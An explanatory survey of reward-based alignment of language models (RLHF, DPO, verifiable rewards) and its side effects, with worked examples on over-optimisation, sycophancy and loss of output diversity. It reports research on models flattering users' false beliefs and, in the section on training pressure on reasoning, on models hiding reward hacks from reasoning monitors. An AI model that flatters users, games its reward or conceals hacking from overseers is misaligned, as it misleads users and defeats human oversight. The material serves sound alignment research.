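# Alternatives to reward-model optimisation for aligning language models

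## Reward optimisation and the three kinds of alternative

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies that turn such models into assistants train them in two stages, first to predict a very large body of text, then to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Most companies base the second stage on rewards. People or other AI systems compare answers the model has written, a statistical formula converts the comparisons into scores, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The goal is alignment, which here means behaviour that fits what users and developers want. Researchers have also looked for alignment methods that rely less on scores. Some methods change the original model as little as possible, some try to preserve the variety of what it can write, and some use exchanges with users to direct its behaviour.

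### From base model to assistant

For any prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of its token probabilities. The response a user sees is therefore one draw from a distribution over every response the model could give.

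In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sampled such distributions directly by asking 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 responses, 604 compared time to a river. Sculptors, pickpockets and weavers each appeared in 13 to 19 per cent of responses (some offered several metaphors), followed by a long tail of fires, glaciers, candles and calligraphers. Changing how a model behaves means moving probability around within a distribution like this.

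A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Its output follows the distribution of the writing it learned from, which is a poor guide to what an assistant should say. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which an assistant should know about but not assert in half of its answers. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model behaves. Its recipes matter a great deal but companies rarely publish them, as Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) complain in *Tülu 3*, so much of what outsiders know comes from a few open projects, such as the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including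 nine days of post-training.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or stronger models write example responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. However, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*) point out that SFT treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same kind of error, and that it trains the model to imitate every example, including the bad ones.

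### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of examples to imitate. As Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, preferences are needed because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Choosing the better of two answers is also often easier than writing a good one. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and applied it to language models around 2019.

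One prompt from the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues illustrates the whole procedure. A 20-year-old man writes on Reddit that he has his first ever date tomorrow. They will cycle half an hour to the beach, and he is nervous and wants tips. The task is to summarise his post in fewer than 48 tokens.

The first step is to sample candidate responses. Summary A, from the study's SFT model, mentions a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. Summary B, from a later model, includes the first date, the cycling, the nerves and the request for tips. (Both summaries are real; the choice between them and the scores below are invented to show the arithmetic.)

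Next, a labeller reads the post and picks the better summary, say B. The researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. Even with this simple criterion, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73 per cent of comparisons. To get more comparisons from each reading, Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

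The third step turns these choices into scores. Because judgements are noisy, the usual tool is a model of choice that outputs a probability, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score r and assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If B scores 1.2 and A scores 0.2, the formula predicts that labellers will choose B about 73 per cent of the time. With a gap of 3 the figure would be 95 per cent. The scores come from a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its weights until the choices that labellers actually made become as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))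 over the whole set of pairs.

Only differences between scores enter the formula. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* notes that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by setting the average score of the human-written summaries to 0. The formula also makes a more serious assumption, that one number per response can represent what people want. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, the lecture on preferences that accompanies Lambert's textbook, lists the ways real preferences violate this assumption: they change during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular, and have several dimensions.

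In the last step the reward model takes over from the labellers. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (classically proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the weights so that better-scoring responses become more likely. The objective is to find the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the responses that π generates, and π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which this stage starts. The KL divergence, which is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over responses drawn from π, measures how far π has moved from π₀. The KL penalty is β times this divergence. A larger β keeps π closer to π₀ but limits how much training can raise the average score.

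For the beach post, suppose training has made summary B ten times as probable as it was under the reference model. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12, so B's net reward falls from 1.2 to 1.08. If B were ten thousand times as probable, the penalty would still be only about 0.46. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it restrains the model without ruling out any response that the reference model could have written.

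Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained to score. This similarity matters because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgements and is reliable only near the examples they judged. Teams can extend that range by repeating the cycle with fresh comparisons.

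### Three variations on the scheme

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues turned that solution round so that it expresses the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the last term, because both responses answer the same prompt. This leaves a loss that a developer can compute from preference pairs and two sets of probabilities. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. DPO keeps the preference data, the Bradley-Terry assumption and the KL penalty, but the reward is now implicit in the language model. Lambert notes in *Direct-Alignment Algorithms* that people often miss this and think DPO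 has no reward. DPO is attractive for practical reasons: in a comparison by Lambert and colleagues, PPO took roughly 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one and had similar average scores.

Another variation changes who compares the responses. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote about ten principles and had a language model decide which of two responses better fitted a given principle. They trained a preference model on these judgements and human judgements of helpfulness, then applied reinforcement learning as in RLHF. According to Lambert, most popular public preference datasets now contain AI judgements. For their dataset, the Olmo 3 developers replaced individual comparisons with a general assumption that the larger of two models writes better. They took the chosen responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model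 of the same family.

Developers can do without learned scores when a computer can check the answer. Lambert and colleagues' method, verifiable rewards, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that gives 10 points if the final number in a mathematics problem is right, or if the response obeys a stated constraint such as a format, and 0 otherwise. They had about 30,000 prompts that could be checked this way. Adding a reward model's scores to the function's scores made the results noisier. They still used a reward model in a minor role, to initialise the network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward. No comparable check exists for a condolence letter or a question about abortion, so verifiable rewards supplement judged preferences more than they replace them.

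Developers combine these stages in different orders. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while the open Apertus 1.5 model went through reinforcement learning before DPO. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) includes models from Olmo 3's RL-Zero branch, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO first.

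### The alternatives, and where judgement enters

All of these methods need a source of judgement about which responses are good. In RLHF, that judgement enters through the labellers' choices, the instructions they receive, the test used to hire them, and the selection of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns the model to a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly. Alternatives that drop the reward model still need this judgement, so it is useful to ask where each one gets it.

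Minimal intervention means getting the wanted behaviour from a base model with a prompt, a few examples or a very small change to its weights. It is called in-context alignment when the weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes. The InstructGPT study used an early version as a baseline. Two of its authors each spent an hour looking for text to put before a user's request so that GPT-3, the base model, would follow instructions, and they chose the text that scored highest on the reward model. GPT-3 received no further training, but the labellers' judgement still influenced the choice of prompt through the reward model. Human judgement can also influence the result earlier, through the base model's training data. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in the later part of base training to prepare the model for later stages of training. Such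 a base model already behaves somewhat like an assistant, so when a short prompt succeeds with it, the choice of training data is partly responsible.

Diversity-preserving methods respond to a different objection, that reward training concentrates probability on too few responses. They change the training objective, the data or the way software samples from the finished model. The method in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, divides the reward for an outcome by the probability that the model already gives it, so a rare answer earns more than an equally good common one. At the optimum, the model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards instead of concentrating on the best. The method changes how training uses the reward but not where the reward comes from, so it does not address objections to the labellers' judgement.

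Interaction-based methods use exchanges with users to direct the model, either during the conversation or later as training data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers had not written the prompts and had to guess from the text what the customer wanted. Interaction-based methods respond to this gap, because a user who rephrases a request or corrects a mistake knows what they want. The boundary with RLHF is blurred. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers converse with a model and choose between two replies at every turn, and updated the model roughly weekly. This was interactive, but the participants were paid annotators with an assigned task. A company that collects thumbs-up clicks from real users and fits a reward model to them is also doing RLHF, with a different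 group of labellers.

### Three levels of diversity

Complaints that language models "all sound the same" conflate properties that can vary independently. The first is how much one model's responses to the same prompt differ. Mode collapse is the extreme loss of this variety, in which the model puts nearly all probability on one or a few of the acceptable answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured their similarity in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. Average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases.

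Models also differ in the range of perspectives they can adopt, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates three goals here. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole spectrum of reasonable answers, possibly within a single response. A steerable model faithfully takes on a particular perspective when asked, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation to one user's values as a form of steerability. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some target population would. A perfectly steerable model could still give the same default answer every time, and a model could vary its wording widely while expressing only one point of view.

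The remaining level is the difference between models. In the same experiments by Jiang and colleagues, responses from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. This level matters most to society at large, because users of different products would still meet different ideas if every model repeated itself but each repeated something different. A method that makes one model's responses more varied does not necessarily make that model less similar to others.

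These similarity figures are less alarming than they look. Schaeffer and colleagues object that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format whatever they say. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs exceeded the 0.8 threshold. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some effect remains, but neither study has a matching set of human answers for comparison.

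### What to measure

Researchers compare these methods on helpfulness, safety, diversity, steerability and cost. Helpfulness usually means how often judges prefer a model's responses to those of a baseline. Safety is harder to define. Ouyang and colleagues first asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They instead asked about narrower things such as violent content or harmful advice. Helpfulness and safety also conflict. In their helpful-and-harmless study, Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other, so a method that reports gains on helpfulness alone may have made the model less safe.

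Measures of diversity depend on what one counts. Schaeffer and colleagues computed an effective number of metaphors for time, meaning the number of equally common metaphors that would give the same spread. This was 6.2 for all responses and 1.9 when they excluded responses that offered a menu of several metaphors. Steerability needs a separate test, which compares what a model writes with the perspective or style requested in the prompt. The resources a method requires include computing time, annotation and the work it leaves to the people who use the model. A developer can try a prompt with almost no effort, but if every user has to write one, that work shifts to the users.

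## What reward optimisation achieves and where the reward misleads

RLHF became the standard way to build assistants because people preferred the results by wide margins. In the InstructGPT study, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to compare outputs on prompts from OpenAI's customers. The labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT about 85 per cent of the time, or about 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a hand-picked prompt. Any method that relies on prompting a base model has to close this remaining gap to match RLHF.

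The training that produced these gains also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some public benchmarks, a loss that *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) discusses as the "alignment tax". Mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage recovered much of the loss without reducing labellers' preference for the model, although some regressions persisted, as *Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

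Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless study, also from 2022, suggested that the alignment tax depends on model size. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered their small models' scores on standard language benchmarks but raised the scores of their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on most of them. They also combined RLHF with training for specialised skills, such as Python programming, without harming the results of either.

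### What preference training adds to supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data has improved a great deal since 2022, so a comparison with GPT-3 is now less useful than measuring what preference training adds to a model that has already had good SFT. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) includes a clean measurement of this on an open model. The experimenters applied DPO to the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3, using preference pairs built in the same way as Olmo 3's, but from two models smaller than the one being trained, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters.

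The average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Scores rose from 31.2 to 42.6 on competition mathematics, from 71.3 to 78.6 on following precise instructions, and from 46.8 to 57.7 on resisting common misconceptions. The largest gain, from 12.2 to 36.1, was on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers in pairs. The other ten benchmarks gained a little over 4 points on average, so the improvement was not limited to a test on which preference training might be expected to help. Reading comprehension barely changed, and one of two programming scores fell slightly. The hypothesis in the title is that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is especially good. If so, preference training has an advantage over imitation, which is limited by the quality of its examples.

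However, the earlier SFT stage still matters after preference training. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) applied DPO to Llama models trained with SFT on three different datasets, and the dataset that gave the best model before DPO also gave the best one after it. According to the same study, clean comparisons between preference-training recipes are difficult because each algorithm determines what kind of data it can use. A score for "RLHF" or "DPO" therefore always partly reflects the data.

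### Better on new inputs, less varied

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested how the training method affects a model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data, which benchmarks like these do not show. It also measured output diversity in the same models.

They compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-N sampling, mainly using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Best-of-N draws several responses to a prompt, here 16 from the SFT model, and returns the one the reward model scores highest. It uses a reward without changing any weights, so including it helps separate the effects of the reward model from those of reinforcement learning.

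One task was to summarise Reddit posts, with about 120,000 posts for training and 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model. Kirk and colleagues tested the models on other Reddit posts and on news articles, which the models had not been trained to summarise. The other task was to follow instructions. They tested this on new instructions similar to those used in training, a mixture from other datasets, and instructions with several steps that build on one another. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer. To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured how varied the word sequences were, how similar the meanings were, and how often sentences from different responses contradicted or implied each other.

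Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF models outperformed SFT models on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and generalised better particularly when the test inputs were furthest from the training data. Results were less consistent for how much each model's performance dropped between familiar and new inputs, since a model's performance can drop further and still be better. However, RLHF models gave substantially less varied responses to the same prompt than SFT models. On some measures, their responses to different prompts were also more alike, which suggests that they write in a similar style whatever the input.

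Diversity-preserving methods have to improve on this trade-off, though the study leaves some doubt about its size. Kirk and colleagues ran their own RLHF training at only one KL weight, β = 0.05, and a larger weight might have preserved more diversity. For the instruction task, the SFT model had learned from outputs of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model already trained with RLHF. That part of the study therefore compares direct reward training with imitation of a reward-trained model, and it may understate the total loss of diversity from the base model.

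### When a higher score means a worse answer

Because a reward model only approximates people's judgements, reinforcement learning finds some responses that the reward model rates too highly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which raising the estimated reward lowers the true reward. Stiennon and colleagues saw this in 2020 with human judges. Light optimisation improved their summaries, but heavy optimisation produced summaries that people disliked even though the reward model rated them highly.

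Collecting enough human judgements to trace the whole curve is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard of quality and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its outputs with the gold model. In most runs they left out the KL penalty, so nothing explicitly kept the language model close to its starting point.

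The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and

R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. Both formulas give the average improvement over the starting model. The constant a governs the early gains, and b governs how quickly errors in the proxy eat into them.

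Suppose that a is 1 and b is 0.25 in the best-of-N formula. The gold score peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, and returns to its starting value at d = 4. Best-of-N reaches a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, so in this example the peak comes at about 150 samples per prompt, and losing all the gains would take about 24 million. Few developers would draw that many. Reinforcement learning has no similar practical limit, because each update starts from the result of the previous one. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gains disappear when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, whatever the constants.

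Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is evidence that the formula holds beyond the data used to choose it. The main weakness is that the gold standard is itself a reward model, which labels comparisons consistently and is therefore a simpler target than a population of people. The rise and fall of the gold-standard score is therefore better established than the particular constants.

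If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, choosing high-scoring responses would select partly for quality and partly for luck. The true score would improve less than the proxy score, but it would still improve. As Gao and colleagues point out, a fall in the true score therefore means that the noise is less well behaved or that something else is wrong, for example that the proxy makes different kinds of errors on responses unlike those in its training data.

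DPO moves the reward into the language model instead of training a separate reward model, but this leaves it just as open to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. It found that win rates rose and then fell with a model's distance d from the reference model, following Gao's formula for reinforcement learning. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithmic term. Correcting DPO for its tendency to favour long answers did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

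Aggressive training is so sensitive to errors in the reward model because their effect is exponential. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 0.05, overrating a response by 0.1 makes its weight before rescaling about 7 times too large, and overrating it by 0.2 makes it about 55 times too large. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the shortfall from using a proxy instead of the true reward grows exponentially with the proxy's error and with 1/β.

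### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Over-optimisation exploits mistakes in the reward model. An accurate reward model can also mislead, because the labellers' preferences may favour something undesirable. The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces it from the labellers' choices to the finished model.

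Sycophancy begins with pairs in which one response endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it. A labeller may prefer the endorsement because it sounds kinder or because they share the misconception. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that evaluators in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

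Reward learning turns this tilt into a difference in scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if labellers choose the agreeing response in 60 per cent of these pairs, its score must exceed the correction's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Comparisons between two agreeing responses, or between two corrections, cannot create such a gap. When pairs differ, the gap depends on the average of these log-odds, so a few strong objections to dangerous flattery can outweigh many slight preferences for pleasant answers. Suppose labellers favour agreement by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it by 95 to 5 in the tenth. The average is negative, so the reward favours correction even though labellers favour agreement in most pairs.

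Optimisation then amplifies whatever gap remains. Let p be the probability that the reference model agrees with the false claim. Shapira and colleagues show that optimal training changes this probability by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the agreeing and correcting responses, and Z is the average over all responses. (They define β the other way up, as the strength of optimisation; the formula here uses the KL weight.)

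Suppose a reference model agrees with a user's mistake 20 per cent of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.41 more than every correction, a gap that corresponds to a 60-to-40 preference among labellers. At the optimum, the trained model agrees about 27 per cent of the time with β at 1, about 66 per cent with β at 0.2, and more than 99 per cent with β at 0.05. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the example shows how a modest preference among labellers could become near-uniform behaviour in a model. If the reference model never agrees, training has nothing to amplify, so a model that is confident of the facts before reward training is largely protected.

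Shapira and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have such gaps. They added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions, or had the user challenge the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the responses endorsing the mistake had the higher average score. The rate was similar for reward models with different architectures.

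These gaps predicted the effect of optimisation. As N grew, best-of-N made sycophantic answers more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and rarer on the remaining prompts, which were the majority. With a different mix of prompts, reward optimisation could therefore reduce sycophancy overall. In Shapira and colleagues' PPO comparison, however, the PPO-tuned checkpoint was more sycophantic overall than the SFT model. The gaps were measured on responses written to instructions, so they may differ from the gaps among answers that a model would give without them.

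Shapira and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of any response that endorses a false claim. In the example above, subtracting 0.41 cancels the labellers' bias towards agreement and returns the model to agreeing 20 per cent of the time. They prove that this correction changes the result of RLHF as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy, but they did not train a model with it. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Such penalties need a reliable detector of agreement during training, and a model may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses, such as selective framing.

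Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if labellers reward answers that match their own beliefs, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response. This matters for methods that learn from users, but they did not test it. OpenAI's withdrawal of an excessively flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows that the general danger arises in practice.

### Training pressure on the model's reasoning

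Automatic checks remove the labellers' tastes from the reward, but a developer can still reward or penalise the wrong thing. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score through an unintended shortcut. Training that also rewards or penalises the written reasoning can make it less reliable for detecting reward hacking.

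Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run of this kind, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, the frequency of hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61 per cent, so anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen an improvement. Meanwhile, features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the 26 per cent figure reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

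In a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. The pressure therefore probably caused the silence about hacking in the other run, though this evidence comes from only two runs.

Leaving a model's reasoning out of the reward may not keep that reasoning honest. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues from an analysis of incentives that training can favour self-serving reasoning whenever it leads to rewarded actions, even if the reasoning itself is not scored.

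### What the remedies fix

Developers can reduce these problems, so an alternative has to compete with reward optimisation at its best. The most direct way is to build a better reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, and so did more comparisons once there were more than about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting new comparisons also helped far more than repeating old ones. Four passes over the same data gave no improvement over one, while four times as much data gave a substantial improvement. However, nobody has a formula for how much data is enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the size of the preference dataset.

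The source of the new comparisons also matters. When Bai and colleagues tested their weekly updates, crowdworkers preferred models trained on comparisons that included the latest models' responses, even when the datasets were the same size. Such comparisons correct errors caused by unfamiliar responses, but they don't remove a bias that labellers bring to every batch, and a more accurate reward model will learn that bias more accurately.

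Ensembles have a similar limit. An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, so a response must score well on most of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors are unbiased, training against a large enough ensemble approaches the result of training against the true reward. But averaging doesn't remove an error that the models share. The preference for agreement appears to be such an error, since Shapira and colleagues found it at similar rates in reward models with different architectures.

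Some of the side effects may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average reward that any method could reach at a given KL divergence from the starting model, then compared real methods with this limit on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-N came close to it. PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt) fell well short, so they moved the model further than their reward gains required. However, Best-of-N generates N responses for every one it returns, so it needs extra computation on every request.

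The simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak, before quality declines, which requires some measure of quality other than the reward being optimised. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but did not improve quality at any given distance, though they caution that this result may depend on their training settings. In their tests, a language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so a developer may be able to find the stopping point on a smaller model. When the reward favours agreement on average, Shapira and colleagues' analysis predicts that sycophancy increases from the first small amount of optimisation, so stopping early can limit the increase but not prevent it.

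## Why optimising a reward narrows what a model says

Kirk and colleagues' RLHF models gave less varied responses than their SFT models. Even a perfect reward model could cause this loss of variety. When β is small compared with the differences between rewards, the model that maximises the RLHF objective puts most of its probability on a few responses.

### The target of training

For a single prompt, the objective is to maximise the average of

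r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

over responses y drawn from the model π, where π₀ is the reference model. The exact solution is the distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the formula as r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Putting that in place of r(y) in the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*, so RLHF in effect moves the model towards this fixed target.

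*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to work out how varied the target is. If the target is narrow, a better algorithm or more computing power only brings the model closer to it.

Their main tool is the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. Dividing one by the other removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] · exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β].

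The ratio in the target therefore depends only on the ratio in the reference model and on the reward gap divided by β.

### How small gaps in reward grow

The exponential that magnifies a reward model's errors also magnifies real differences in quality. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher, that response is about 2.7 times as probable as the other under the target distribution when β is 0.1, and about 148 times as probable when β is 0.02. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the factor exceeds 10⁴³.

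Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses means that labellers would choose the higher-scoring one 52.5 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than chance.

With more than two responses, the highest-scoring one takes probability from all the others. Suppose a reference model is equally likely to compare time to a river, a thief, a weaver, a fire or a glacier, and the river scores 0.1 higher than the other four. The river's share rises from 20 per cent to about 40 per cent when β is 0.1, and to about 97 per cent when β is 0.02.

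When the reference model rarely gives the response with the higher reward, β determines which response is more likely in the target. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one good answer has a reward of 0.75 and another has a reward of 1, but the reference model makes the first about 6.7 times as likely. The formula predicts that the target makes them equally likely when β is about 0.13. The researchers checked this by training a toy model with 100 possible outputs, and the more likely answer did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

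A larger β therefore gives a more varied target, and the title of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is stronger than its result. The abstract limits the claim to common settings, such as a weak KL penalty. In the paper's toy experiments, a large β spread probability over more of the good answers but also left more on the poor ones.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, explain this trade-off by splitting the KL penalty in two:

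−β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · H(π) + β · E[log π₀(y)].

H(π) is the model's entropy, which is larger when its probability is more spread out. The other term is larger when the model gives responses that the reference model considers likely. Raising β to get more variety therefore also keeps the model closer to the reference model's behaviour, good and bad. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity and propose separate weights for its two parts. However, the penalty is also the only part of the objective that favours variety, and without it the best model would always give the highest-scoring response.

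### Answers with equal rewards

When two responses have the same reward, the exponential in the ratio equals 1, so the target keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities, whatever the value of β. This is common with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer typically gets the same reward.

Suppose 30 per cent of a model's attempts at a problem use one correct method, 2 per cent use another correct method, and the rest are wrong. With a small β, the wrong answers nearly vanish from the target, and the two correct methods rise to about 94 and 6 per cent. The first method is still 15 times as common as the second, and lowering β further cannot change that ratio.

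GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they call a target diverse only if it gives every high-reward response a high probability. Many reference models would fail this demanding standard before any reward training. At the optimum, equal rewards do not reduce the variety among correct answers, but they also do not make a rarely used method more likely relative to the model's most common one.

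Another explanation for lost variety blames the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), has a reputation for settling on one peak of a distribution, while the reversed version, KL(π₀ ‖ π), has a reputation for covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the reversed penalty has the optimum

β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant larger than every reward. (This holds if the reference model can already produce a response with the highest reward.) Responses with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they again keep the reference model's ratio. Reversing the penalty doesn't help the rarer answer.

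### How majorities become near-unanimous

Sycophancy is one case of a modest preference among labellers growing into near-uniform behaviour. Slocum and colleagues prove a general rule: if a fraction p of labellers prefers y to a single alternative, the target probability of y is proportional to

π₀(y) · p^(1/β).

This follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the reward gap is log[p/(1 − p)]. Dividing this gap by β and taking the exponential gives the odds, p/(1 − p), raised to the power 1/β.

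Suppose 60 per cent of labellers prefer one response and 40 per cent prefer the other, and the reference model gives both the same probability. With β at 0.1, raising the odds of 1.5 to the tenth power gives about 58, so the target gives the majority's choice a probability of about 98 per cent and the minority's about 2 per cent. An 80/20 split becomes 99.9999 to 0.0001. The target would match the labellers' 60/40 split only with β at 1, and Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set it between 0.01 and 0.1.

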